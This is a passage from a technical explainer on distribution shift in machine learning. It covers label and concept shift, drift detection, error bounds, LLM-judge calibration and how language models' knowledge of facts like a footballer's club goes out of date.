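The opposite mistake is also possible. If the prevalence does rise to 20%, but a new variant of the disease lowers the test's sensitivity to 60%, then 20% of people test positive and the estimate is only 12.5%.

The positive rate alone can't reveal either mistake, since any rate between 10% and 90% is consistent with some prevalence. With richer inputs, we can use a check proposed by Lipton and colleagues, which reweights the training inputs by the estimated q(y)/p(y) and compares them with the new inputs. If label shift is the only change, the two sets should match apart from sampling error. A clear mismatch shows that something else has changed, but a match on a few measured features is weaker evidence that nothing else has.

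*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) proves that, with two answers, EM can still find the true prevalence when p(x ∣ y) changes, as long as the ratio between the two answers' input distributions stays the same. In the clinic, a cough could become more common among both sick and healthy people, provided that it remained equally strong evidence of flu. The cold in the example breaks this condition because it makes a positive result weaker evidence. When González and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift, none of the methods they tested handled all of them.

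The same problem affects language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the inversion formula to such judges. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, its raw score is too high for any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for any above that. The formula corrects this if the judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades.

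A judge's error rates may not be the same for every model it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false positive rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models saves labelling work, but in one of Fiedler's comparisons it put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Human labels for some of each model's answers would have revealed the difference in error rates.

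### Label bias in language models

People also use language models as classifiers without training them on the task, by giving the model a text and a list of labels and asking which label fits. Such a model has no training mix p(y) for the task, but it can still be biased towards some labels whatever the text. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "good" and "atrocious". The model is more likely to choose "good" partly because that word is more frequent in its training text, and that frequency is unrelated to how many of the reviews it is classifying are positive.

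Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured this preference in three models built to return a probability for each label on a list. They averaged each model's probabilities over many texts to get its "implicit prior", and compared it with the true shares:

| Task and label | True share | Average probability from the models |
|---|---|---|
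| Financial news, "neutral" | 59.5% | 41.0% from Jev, 22.7% from Nimble-9B |
| Online posts, "hate speech" | 30.9% | 44–58% across all three models |

Jev is a commercial model released in September 2026, and Nimble-9B is an open model. The preference did not appear on every task. On a task that sorts questions into six types, Jev's averages were within 5.2 points of the true shares. Extra training did not always help either. Nimble-9B labelled 285 of 565 neutral financial sentences as positive, while the general-purpose model it was built from labelled 159 of them as positive.

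Iqbal and his co-authors then resampled the test texts to create label shift and applied EM, using the implicit prior as p(y). On the hate-speech task, EM reduced the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy only from 27.1 to 25.4 points. Recalibrating on labelled examples before applying EM reduced it to 7.1. The gap was 27.9 points even without the shift, so the changed mix was not the main problem. EM can correct for a changed mix, but not for errors the model was already making about which posts are hateful.

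Using the true shares for p(y) instead gave worse calibration than no correction on both tasks in the table. The formula divides by p(y) to remove the base rate already in the model's probabilities. If those probabilities reflect a base rate of 50% hateful posts, dividing by the true share of 31% removes the wrong amount.

A small number of labelled examples helped more than any of the label-free corrections. On the hate-speech task, Iqbal and colleagues found that DeBERTa, an older language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier, needed at most 250 labelled examples to outperform Jev.

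## What goes wrong when the right answer to the same input changes?

If a US state raises its income limit for food stamps, a household that didn't qualify last month may qualify now, even though nothing about the household has changed. This is concept shift, in which p(y ∣ x) becomes q(y ∣ x) while p(x) stays the same. It can also occur between places. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) points out that US states have different eligibility rules, so a model trained in one state may be wrong about identical households in another.

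Under concept shift, even a model that had learned every right answer would be wrong about the households whose eligibility had changed.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish four patterns of change over time:

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new answer replaces the old one at a single moment | A regulation takes effect |
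| Gradual | Both answers occur for a while, and the new one becomes more common | A bank's branches adopt new lending criteria one at a time |
| Incremental | The answer passes through intermediate stages | A changing climate slowly alters the harvest from the same field |
| Recurring | An earlier answer becomes right again | Holiday spending habits return each winter |

The pattern of change affects how useful the old data are. After a sudden change, the old labels for the affected inputs are wrong. During a gradual change, the same input can have two right answers in the same week, and a model can at best give each a suitable probability. If changes recur, it is useful to keep old models. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) analysed INSECTS, a benchmark stream with five known change points and a controlled temperature. Three of the six stretches between changes had nearly the same relationship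 between inputs and answers, so a model from the first could have been reused in the other two.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

As the swapped cats and dogs showed, new inputs without labels can't reveal a pure concept shift. The proof uses a similar case that Michel mentions, in which the answer to every yes-or-no question flips:

1. In world A, nothing has changed, so q(y ∣ x) = p(y ∣ x). In world B, every answer has flipped, so q(y ∣ x) = 1 − p(y ∣ x).
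2. The inputs follow p(x) in both worlds, so any sample of new inputs is equally likely in A and in B.
3. A method that uses only the old labelled examples and the new inputs must therefore make the same predictions in both worlds.
4. If those predictions are wrong for a share e of the inputs in world A, they are wrong for a share 1 − e in world B.

A method with a 5% error rate in world A has a 95% error rate in world B, and no method can achieve an average error rate below 50% across the two. Reweighting doesn't help, because the importance weight q(x)/p(x) equals 1 for every input in both worlds, so weighted training is the same as ordinary training.

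Real changes rarely flip every answer, but the argument applies to any group of inputs whose answers might have changed. To find out whether they have, developers need some new labels or outside knowledge, such as the text of the new food stamp rules.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove more broadly that a method with no labels from the data it meets in use cannot guarantee success unless the old and new inputs are similar and some classifier in the chosen family does well on both distributions. Both conditions are necessary even if p(y ∣ x) stays the same. They also describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves results on one and badly harms them on the other.

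### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. For any yes-or-no classifier h from a family H,

ε_q(h) ≤ ε_p(h) + ½ · d(p, q) + λ

The left-hand side is the error rate in use. The terms on the right are:

- ε_p(h), the error rate on the training distribution, which developers can estimate from held-out labelled examples.
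- ½ · d(p, q), a measure of how much the inputs differ. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the training inputs and some share of the inputs in use. This term is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair in H. Estimating it takes no labels.
- λ, the joint error, which is the smallest total of ε_p and ε_q that a single classifier in H can achieve. Estimating it takes labels from both distributions.

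When developers estimate d from samples, the bound has a fourth term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong in use, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_q(h) is at most ε_q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in use. That rate is at most ½ · d(p, q) higher than their rate of disagreement in training. In training they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_p(h) + ε_p(h*). Adding these up gives the bound, since ε_p(h*) + ε_q(h*) = λ.

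In a pure concept shift the inputs don't change, so d is zero and λ accounts for all the harm. Suppose a new rule reverses the right answer for 20% of households. Any single classifier must be wrong about each of them either before or after the change, so λ is at least 20%, and it is exactly 20% if H contains the old rule. A model with a training error of 5% can have an error of up to 25% in use. Its actual error is between 15% and 25%, because some of its old mistakes may have become right answers. In world B, λ is 100%, so the bound is useless.

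A large λ doesn't always mean that the answers have changed. The family may instead be too simple to do well on both distributions. For the program that sees only the word "sick", the smallest total comes from always choosing "ill", which gives λ = 10% + 60% = 70% even though no message has changed its meaning.

Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference in right answers to be small in practice, so they concentrated on measuring d. Their example was a spam filter that moves to a new user, and they assumed that people mostly agree about what spam is. That seems reasonable for a new user, but it would be a poor assumption for a new food stamp rule.

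### Where there is no old answer to compare

Later bounds replace λ with the average difference between the old and new answers. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this average is ill-defined when some inputs in use lie outside the support of the training data. If one message in ten is in a language absent from training, the training distribution doesn't determine p(y ∣ x) for those messages, so we could fill in any value. That choice can change the average difference by up to 10 percentage points, and no amount of data would show which figure is right.

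Chen and Xia instead compare each input in use with nearby inputs from training:

1. They find the cheapest way to move the training inputs onto the inputs in use, where the cost is the distance moved. A small penalty spreads each input over several neighbours and makes the solution unique. The minimum cost, including the penalty, is their measure of covariate shift, S_cov.
2. For each matched pair, they measure the distance between the distribution of answers at the training input and the distribution at the input in use.
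3. They average this distance over all the pairs to get their measure of concept shift, S_con.

Their bound is

error in use ≤ error in training + a · S_cov + b · S_con

The constant a reflects how sharply the model's output can change with the input, and how strongly that change affects the loss. The constant b reflects how sharply the loss changes with the right answer. Unlike the 2010 bound, this one also covers tasks whose answer is a number.

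Chen and Xia applied the bound to data from a competition on predicting the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their stability. The data covered 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. They trained a small neural network on the 60 families that were easiest to fit and tested it on each of the other 120. The bound was usually just above the actual error. They think thousands of entrants failed to find a good solution because of a large concept shift between families.

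That diagnosis needs some caution, because S_con isn't always zero when the rule stays the same. Suppose every square metre adds $2,000 to the price of a flat, both in training and in use. If the method matches a 50 m² flat in training with a 60 m² flat in use, their prices differ by $20,000, and S_con counts that difference as concept shift. The estimate of S_con can also be too high when the same input can have several answers. Some of the apparent concept shift between enzyme families may therefore come from differences in their inputs, or from noise.

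### Detecting the change once labels arrive

With new labels, developers can monitor the error rate. A well-known algorithm from 2004, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), does this in four steps:

1. After the i-th label, compute the error rate so far, rᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/i).
2. Store the values from the point where rᵢ + sᵢ was lowest as r_min and s_min.
3. If rᵢ + sᵢ reaches r_min + 2 · s_min, issue a warning and start training a new model, while the old one keeps making predictions.
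4. If rᵢ + sᵢ reaches r_min + 3 · s_min, declare a drift, switch to the new model and start counting again.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on its first 1,000 labelled cases, and then its error rate jumps from 10% to 30%. The warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.8%. If the errors are evenly spaced, the warning comes after about 50 more labels and the drift alarm after about 105. If the change comes after 10,000 cases instead, the alarm takes about 310 labels, because the new errors are averaged over a longer record. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) describes this loss of sensitivity, which newer detectors reduce by using only recent cases.

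A rise in errors doesn't show which kind of shift caused it, and a detector can also raise an alarm by chance. Oda compared several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 examples, most of them with a change halfway through. DDM raised an alarm in more than half of the streams that had no change. A detector that used only the inputs found covariate shift within 1,000 examples but missed every concept shift, as expected from the two-worlds argument.

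Oda's own method trains two classifiers to tell old examples from new ones. One uses only the inputs, and the other uses the inputs and their labels. If the labels don't help, there is no sign that p(y ∣ x) has changed. In these tests the method detected every shift and identified its kind, with no false alarms in 40 runs. When the old and new inputs barely overlap, it returns "incomparable", which is more cautious than computing a number anyway, as Chen and Xia's method does.

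Identifying the kind of shift can save labels. On one stream with a concept shift, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. On the stream with only a covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labels but raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

### What late labels cost

These methods can't react to a concept shift before the labels arrive. In Oda's tests, detection took 1,300 examples when labels came immediately, 2,300 when they came 1,000 examples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. The delay had no effect on detecting covariate shift, which needs no labels.

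In practice, delays can be much longer. As *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* notes, a lender may learn of a default only months after granting the loan. Suppose a lender makes 100 decisions a day and learns each outcome 180 days later. If its error rate jumps from 10% to 30%, it will make 3,600 extra mistakes before it receives the first label for a decision made after the change. DDM then needs only about one more day of labels to raise the alarm, so a better detector would shorten the delay by a day at most.

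The lender also never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so if a change in the economy makes some of them good customers, it has no labels that show this. Approving a few of them at random would provide some of these labels, at the risk of more defaults.

Late labels may already be out of date when they arrive. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) compares the label delay with the time the concept takes to change. If the delay is a quarter of that time, the label arrives before the new concept has fully replaced the old one. If the delay is twice that time, the concept behind the label is gone when the label arrives, so retraining on it teaches the model an outdated rule.

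A system that detects a shift without labels may still need them to recover. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tested a system that switches to a safe fallback after an alarm and waits for labels before resuming normal work. On the tumour images from *WILDS*, the longest label delay barely slowed detection but made recovery 44% slower.

### How common is each kind of shift?

The best evidence on concept shift comes from tabular data, where each row is a person or an event and each column is a recorded feature. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called WhyShift from five data sets of US census and traffic records. They trained models in one place or year and tested them in another, using 22 methods and more than 86,000 configurations. They then compared the old and new answers on inputs common to both settings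 to divide each loss of accuracy between covariate shift and concept shift.

They examined 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of them, concept shift caused more than half of the fall, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. Seven selected cases, including one with a smaller fall, show how much the mix varies:

| What the model predicts | Training → use | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
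|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
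| Income above $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last case by changing the proportions of the age groups. In the only natural case of change over time, most of the fall came from covariate shift, so a gap of seven years did not by itself produce much concept shift.

Missing features may explain why concept shift is so common in these data. The income model did badly in Puerto Rico partly because the data didn't record how well people spoke English. Adding that feature reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1, so much of the apparent change in the rule was actually a change in the inputs. The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota, so developers need to know what differs between two particular places.

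New labels helped too, especially for the group whose answers had changed most, mainly college-educated people in jobs such as management and teaching. Adding 250 examples from that group improved accuracy more than adding 250 random examples from Puerto Rico.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), a later version of the study, covers eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Concept shift was still the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. These figures don't apply directly to images or text, where Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift because a picture or a sentence usually contains most of the information needed to give the right answer.

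### Credit models in the pandemic

Khan and Sadaoui cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a cause of sudden change in consumer behaviour. Credit models show how an unrecorded cause can produce a concept shift. A typical loan application asks about income and debts, but has no field for whether the applicant's employer is about to close. If u is this missing fact, then

p(default ∣ x) = Σ p(default ∣ x, u) · p(u ∣ x)

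with the sum over the possible values of u. Suppose that, among applicants with the same form, 4% default if their employer stays open and 30% if it closes. With 1% of employers closing, the overall chance of default is 4.3%. With 20% closing, it is 9.2%. A model trained before the pandemic would still report 4.3%, although the effect of losing a job hasn't changed. Reddy and colleagues argue that such hidden causes are widespread in real data, and show that features related to the hidden cause can improve predictions. Here, the applicant's industry might be one.

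Government relief made the change harder to see. In the United States, the CARES Act of March 2020 required lenders who agreed to postpone a borrower's payments to keep reporting the borrower as up to date if the borrower had been up to date before. Missed payments are normally an early sign of trouble, but many of them therefore didn't appear in credit records.

### Library calls that no longer work

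Coding models face concept shift when programmers change the software libraries that the models learned to use. In pandas, a Python library for working with tables, programmers used to add rows to a table with a method called append. The developers of pandas deprecated append in January 2022, advising programmers to use a function called concat instead, and removed it in version 2.0 in April 2023. A user may make the same request as before, but a model that learned from older code may suggest append, which now fails.

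The change was sudden for each programmer who upgraded, but gradual across all users, because people ran old and new versions at the same time. The version number plays the same role as the English column in the census data. If the prompt includes it, the right answer stays the same, and a model that has learned the difference between versions can choose correctly.

Labels also arrive much faster than they do for loans. If a coding agent runs its suggestion and the code fails, it gets an error message within seconds and can try something else. A deprecated call that still works produces at most a warning, which is easy to ignore. If an update changes what a function returns without breaking it, there may be no message, and only a test of the result will catch the mistake.

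## Which kind of shift is a footballer's transfer?

Cristiano Ronaldo's move to Al Nassr is concept shift if the input x is only a question about his club, and covariate shift if x also includes the date. Transfers also change how often each club is the right answer across all players, as in label shift, but they violate label shift's assumption that the distribution of questions for a given answer stays the same.

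### The question without a date

Let x be the question "Which club does Cristiano Ronaldo play for?" and y the name of a club. People asked this question in both 2019 and 2026, but the right answer changed from Juventus to Al Nassr. This fits the definition of concept shift, in which identical inputs may have different labels at different times (*Drift Happens*, 2026).

The date is a missing fact here, like the closing employer in the credit example. If t is the date of a text,

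p(y ∣ x) = Σ p(y ∣ x, t) · p(t ∣ x)

with the sum over all dates. Suppose that 60% of the training texts that answer the question date from Ronaldo's years at Real Madrid, 25% from Juventus and 15% from Al Nassr. Then p(y ∣ x) is 60%, 25% and 15% for the three clubs. In December 2026 every questioner wants the current club, so q(y ∣ x) is 100% for Al Nassr. The right club for any given date is the same as ever, and only the mix of dates has changed.

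Researchers have long called such a missing variable a hidden context. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, describe a system that moved work away from overloaded computers in a cluster. The system had data only on queue lengths, but the length that indicated an overload depended on the kind of work, which was not in the data.

Language models often lack the date in the same way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) observes that models treat all training text as if it came from the same time. Users leave the date out too. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) found that up to 30% of the questions in existing collections have answers that change over time. It estimates that only about 10% of the questions in one of those collections contain a phrase that specifies the context.

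*A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) proves that a distribution drifts if and only if the data and the time are statistically dependent. For example, knowing the year helps someone guess Ronaldo's club but not the capital of France.

Whether the answer has changed also depends on the date you start from. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) compares the recorded answer at a model's cutoff with the answer now. By that definition, Ronaldo's club has changed for a model with a cutoff in June 2022, when he was at Manchester United, but not for one with a cutoff in June 2025. If the newer model still answers "Juventus", a change since its cutoff can't be the reason, and its training text probably included the right answer. The formula above still gives a concept shift, because it compares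 today's answers with those in all of the training text. New labels are the obvious remedy for the older model, but the newer one's training text may already include them.

### The question with a date

Now let x be the question together with a date. The answer to "Which club did Ronaldo play for in March 2012?" is Real Madrid, whether someone asks in 2012 or in 2026. *Set the Clock* (2024) records each fact as a question with a list of answers and the period in which each answer is correct. A transfer ends one period and starts another without changing the answer for any earlier date. Since p(y ∣ x, t) stays the same and only the dates change, this is covariate shift.

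Developers can apply the same idea to other shifts. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) describes adding an indicator of the domain or task to the input when the same example has contradictory answers in training and in use. The paper calls concept shift "label shift".

There is evidence that language models can use a date this way. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four open models prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They ran each prompt again with a different year, and replaced the model's internal state at the end of the person's name with the state from the first run. This raised the score of the answer for the first year and lowered the score of the answer for the second, but hardly changed the scores of other answers for that person. The change was mostly specific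 to the person, since an average "year" adjustment taken from other people reproduced at most about a quarter of it. The experiment used only facts from 2010 to 2020 that the models already got right, so it shows how a model selects a club it has already learned.

A date after the cutoff is different because it has no support in the training data. Suppose the training text ends in June 2025 and every question is about December 2026. The importance weight is then undefined for the questions, and zero for every training example because no question is about the dates the examples cover. The weighted empirical risk is therefore zero for any model, so minimising it provides no training signal.

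This makes time harder to deal with than place. Zhang and Choi also study questions such as "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?", whose answer is first in Tokyo and third in Shanghai. If the training data contain too little text from Shanghai, developers can collect more today, but they can't collect next year's text. An article from 2025 may include the 2027 end date of a player's contract, but clubs often sell players before their contracts end.

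As Chen and Xia show for inputs outside the support, the training distribution leaves the answer open. A model therefore needs a further assumption, usually that the last known answer still holds. Harries, Sammut and Horn, in *Extracting Hidden Context*, give the example of a decision tree for predicting the stock market, with one rule for years before a certain date and another for years after it. Since the year only increases, the tree will apply the later rule to all future cases. Dhingra and colleagues built the same assumption into one of their systems, which had a separate model for each year from 2010 to 2018 and sent any later question to the 2018 model. In Ronaldo's case, this assumption gives the right answer in December 2026 if the last year in training is 2023 or later.

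How safe it is to rely on an old answer depends on the question. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never. It also separates questions whose rate of change is stable from those whose rate depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change within hours during the Games but not between them. A footballer's club also seems to change at a rate that depends on circumstances, because most transfers happen in a few short windows each year. An answer from October is therefore more likely to still be right in December than one from June is in September, though both are about the same age.

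### The mix of clubs

Suppose two clubs, A and B, have 25 players each, and users ask about every player equally often. A model assigns a probability of 95% to each player's club. Five players then move from A to B, so A has 20 players and B has 30. The share of questions whose correct answer is A falls from 50% to 40%, and the share for B rises from 50% to 60%.

Label shift requires p(x ∣ y) to stay the same, but the transfers have changed which players the questions with the answer B are about, and in what proportions. Each of the five newcomers has gone from 0% of those questions to 3.3%, and each of the original players from 4% to 3.3%.

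The correction for label shift fails even if someone supplies the new mix. It multiplies the probability of A by 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 and that of B by 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. For a player who has moved:

- A gets 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.
- B gets 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06.
- After rescaling, A has a probability of 93% and B has 7%.

The model is still wrong about all five. The figure for the 20 players who stayed at A also falls from 95% to 93%, because the correction uses no information that distinguishes them from those who left.

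Estimating the new mix from the model's outputs doesn't work either. The questions haven't changed, so neither have the outputs, and both inversion and EM would still give 50% for each club. If A and B instead swapped one player each, the mix would stay at 50% each, but two of the model's answers would be wrong.

González and colleagues define concept shift as a change in both p(y ∣ x) and p(x ∣ y), and a transfer changes both. A famous player's transfer may also change p(x), because people may ask about him more often. The date is a hidden variable that affects both x and y, and Reddy and colleagues point out that with such a variable, all of these changes can happen together.

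### Other failures

The same analysis separates several failures that can look alike to a user. The table assumes that the question contains no date:

| What happened | Kind of shift | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| A player made his debut after the cutoff | Covariate shift without support | Outside documents or newer training text |
| Users ask much more about one club's players | Covariate shift with support, and possibly label shift | Importance weights or more training examples about those players |
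| A stadium has a new name, and users ask what it is | Concept shift | New labels or outside documents |
| Users mention the stadium by its new name | Covariate shift, without support if the name is newer than the training text | The old name next to the new one |
| A player goes out on loan | Concept shift, which reverses if he returns | New labels or outside documents, and a more precise question |

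**A new player.** A closed-book model that names a club for a new player is guessing, not giving an outdated answer. Telling the model the date may suggest that it is missing something, but doesn't tell it the player's club.

When a club is in the news, people ask about its players more often. If the model does worse on these players than on others, its overall error rate rises, as it did when more customers wrote in slang. If interest in all of the club's players grows by the same factor, p(x ∣ y) also stays the same, so the change counts as label shift as well as covariate shift. The transfers between A and B only resembled this case.

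**A renamed stadium.** The National reports that Ronaldo scored his 988th goal at Al Awwal Park, which was called Mrsool Park when he joined Al Nassr. A model trained on text from before the change would give an outdated answer to "What is the name of Al Nassr's stadium?" It might also fail on "Which club plays at Al Awwal Park?", though the club hasn't changed. The user could fix the second failure by adding "formerly Mrsool Park" to the question.

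**A player on loan** plays for one club while under contract to another, so "Which club does he belong to?" can have two defensible answers on the same day, and a date doesn't settle which one the user wants. In their test sets, Dhingra and colleagues accept every answer that is valid at the time, while Niwa and colleagues drop years with more than one right answer. If the player returns when the loan ends, the change is recurring, and Widmer and Kubat's algorithms store old rules for such changes.

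### What to do about it, and what remains unexplained

With the bare question, a changed answer calls for new labels, which for a language model means text from after the transfer.

If we treat the date as part of the input, it makes sense to state it in the prompt. This can help the model choose between clubs that appear in its training data, but it can't give a model with a cutoff in June 2022 the information that Ronaldo later joined Al Nassr.

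Adding an outside document to the prompt, such as a match report from this week, changes the input again. The model then needs to find the player's club in the report instead of recalling it. The names and scores may be new, but reading reports was a common task in training.

None of these readings explains why the model sounds sure. The three definitions compare the training distribution with the one in use, and don't involve the model's own probabilities. Two models could both answer "Juventus", one with a probability of 95% and the other with 40%, and the shift would be the same. If anything, we would expect the model to be unsure, because the training text names different clubs for the same player. Dhingra and colleagues suggested that such conflicts could leave a model with low confidence in every club.

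Low confidence is a poor sign that a fact has changed. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models on facts such as who coaches a team or leads a government. They measured how well existing methods, based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency, separated facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that hadn't. The methods scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

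## How quickly do language models fall behind the world?

A language model's weights stay the same after training, while people keep writing new text and facts keep changing. How quickly the model falls behind depends on what we measure. Its ability to predict new text declines gradually over years, but its answer about a football club's coach can be wrong the day after its cutoff.

### Drift in web text

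Thomas and colleagues measured how text changed over time in three collections of web pages that developers use to train language models: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), Nemotron-CC (2013–2024) and DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022). All three come from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly downloads a large sample of the web, but their makers filtered the pages differently, so a trend that appears in all three is unlikely to come from one team's filter. A page's year is the year Common Crawl downloaded it, so a page in the 2020 data may have been online since 2012. The measured change between years is therefore probably smaller than the change in what people wrote.

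Even so, the text changed steadily. The typical page grew longer and easier to compress. The mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from the 2013 mix almost every year. To compare meaning, the researchers used another model to turn each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pages with similar content, and averaged the embeddings for each year. Within a single collection, the average moved about as far over the years as DCLM's average was from Nemotron's in 2013.

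Topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage to pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of different websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections. Some of the drift therefore comes from a change in how the web is collected. This affects a model trained on the older crawls just as a change in the web itself would, because its training data lacks the sites that the newer crawls added.

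AI-written text accounts for some of the recent change. A detector's estimate of its share was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of phrases common in chatbot output, such as "rich tapestry". But the other trends began years earlier, so AI text can't be the main cause of the overall drift.

### Models trained on a single year

To see how much this matters to a model, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of each collection. Every model learned from the same amount of text, about 8.2 billion tokens. They then tested the models on text from every year. If L(s, t) is the average log loss on text from year t for the model trained on year s, then

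excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The subtraction is needed because text from some years is harder to predict. Suppose the 2014 model has a loss of 3.00 on text from 2014 and 3.10 on text from 2020, while the 2020 model has a loss of 3.04 on text from 2020. The 2014 model's excess loss is 0.06, so it typically gives the right token about 6% less probability than the 2020 model does. The other 0.04 of the 2014 model's increase in loss comes from the 2020 text being harder to predict.

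In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap between years widened. It was also larger for old models on new text than for new models on old text. Developers always face the first, harder case because they can't train on text that hasn't been written yet.

Thomas and colleagues say only that the asymmetry makes sense because time runs one way. New vocabulary is a likely cause. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence, the name of a new virus is the next token 1 time in 10,000 in old text and 1 time in 100 in new text. A model that reproduces the old frequencies has an excess loss of 0.036 on the new text, because its loss is high each time the name appears. A model that reproduces the new frequencies has an excess loss of only 0.009 on the old text, because it gives just 1% of its probability to a name that rarely appears. Words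 that fall out of use have the opposite effect, but people keep writing about old events for decades, so the web probably gains names faster than it loses them. The wider crawl of 2017 may also add to the asymmetry, if the later data include the older kinds of site as well as the new ones.

The sizes of these losses don't carry over to commercial models, which learn from many years of text at once.

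### Why the loss can't tell changed text from changed facts

An old model might do worse on new text because the inputs have changed or because the right answers have. If every model had learned its own year perfectly, the excess loss would be

excess loss = Σ p_t(x) · Σ p_t(y ∣ x) · log(p_t(y ∣ x)/p_s(y ∣ x))

where the outer sum runs over inputs and the inner one over possible next tokens. Under pure covariate shift the ratio in the logarithm is always 1, so the whole expression is zero, and any excess loss would be a sign of concept shift. Real models are not perfect, though, and one trained on few sports pages will predict them badly, just as the complaint classifier did badly on slang.

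Running text also poses a difficulty, because each token is first an answer to predict and then part of the input for the next prediction. Suppose the share of football pages on the web doubles. After the words "The manager of", club names become more likely, and shop and hotel names less likely. This is concept shift by definition, because p(y ∣ x) has changed, even though no manager has changed jobs. A change that looks like a shift in inputs for whole pages is therefore partly a change in the answers that follow their opening words.

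A change in a fact may barely affect the loss, because it concerns so few tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 names a footballer's current club, and after a summer of transfers the model's probability for the right club falls from 0.9 to 0.01 in every case. The loss at those tokens rises by 4.5, but the average over all the text rises by only 0.00045, even though the model is now wrong about every player's club.

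### Old scores as a guide to new ones

Developers rely more on benchmark scores than on loss, and most benchmarks combine examples from many years into one score. Thomas and colleagues split the scores by date instead. They tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated examples, which together span 1999 to 2025. The 19 consist of 13 different models and, for six of them, a second version that writes out its reasoning before answering. The tasks include answering questions about company reports, classifying patents and deciding whether a legal passage cites a particular case.

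The models themselves stayed fixed throughout, so a "later" score is simply a score on later examples. For each model and task, the researchers tried to predict the next year's or month's score from the earlier ones:

| Prediction based on | Average error, next year | Average error, next month |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all earlier scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| The latest score only | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
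| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Using only the latest score cut the yearly error by 35%. Older scores were worse guides, and the largest errors grew the most as the scores aged. A method that looks for a trend is more useful for single months, perhaps because they are noisier than years.

A difference of one point can decide which model a company chooses. On a task that assigns scientific papers to subject areas by their titles, Llama 3.1 70B had the best average of all earlier scores in each of 11 years, but Qwen3 32B with written reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. Lower prediction errors don't always lead to better choices. At monthly resolution, choosing by the latest score found the best model less often than choosing by the overall average, because most of the reduction in prediction error came from errors that all the models shared.

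Scores can also rise on newer examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did worse on newer examples in a test that asks which paper a citation refers to, but better on newer examples in StreamingQA, a set of closed-book questions about news articles. The newest of those articles is from December 2020, so the rise doesn't show how the models handle recent news. The web may contain more text about the events of 2020 than about those of 2007, which could explain the rise. The citation scores could have fallen for a reason other than outdated knowledge. The models had to choose from all the papers cited in the same article, so longer reference lists would make the task harder.

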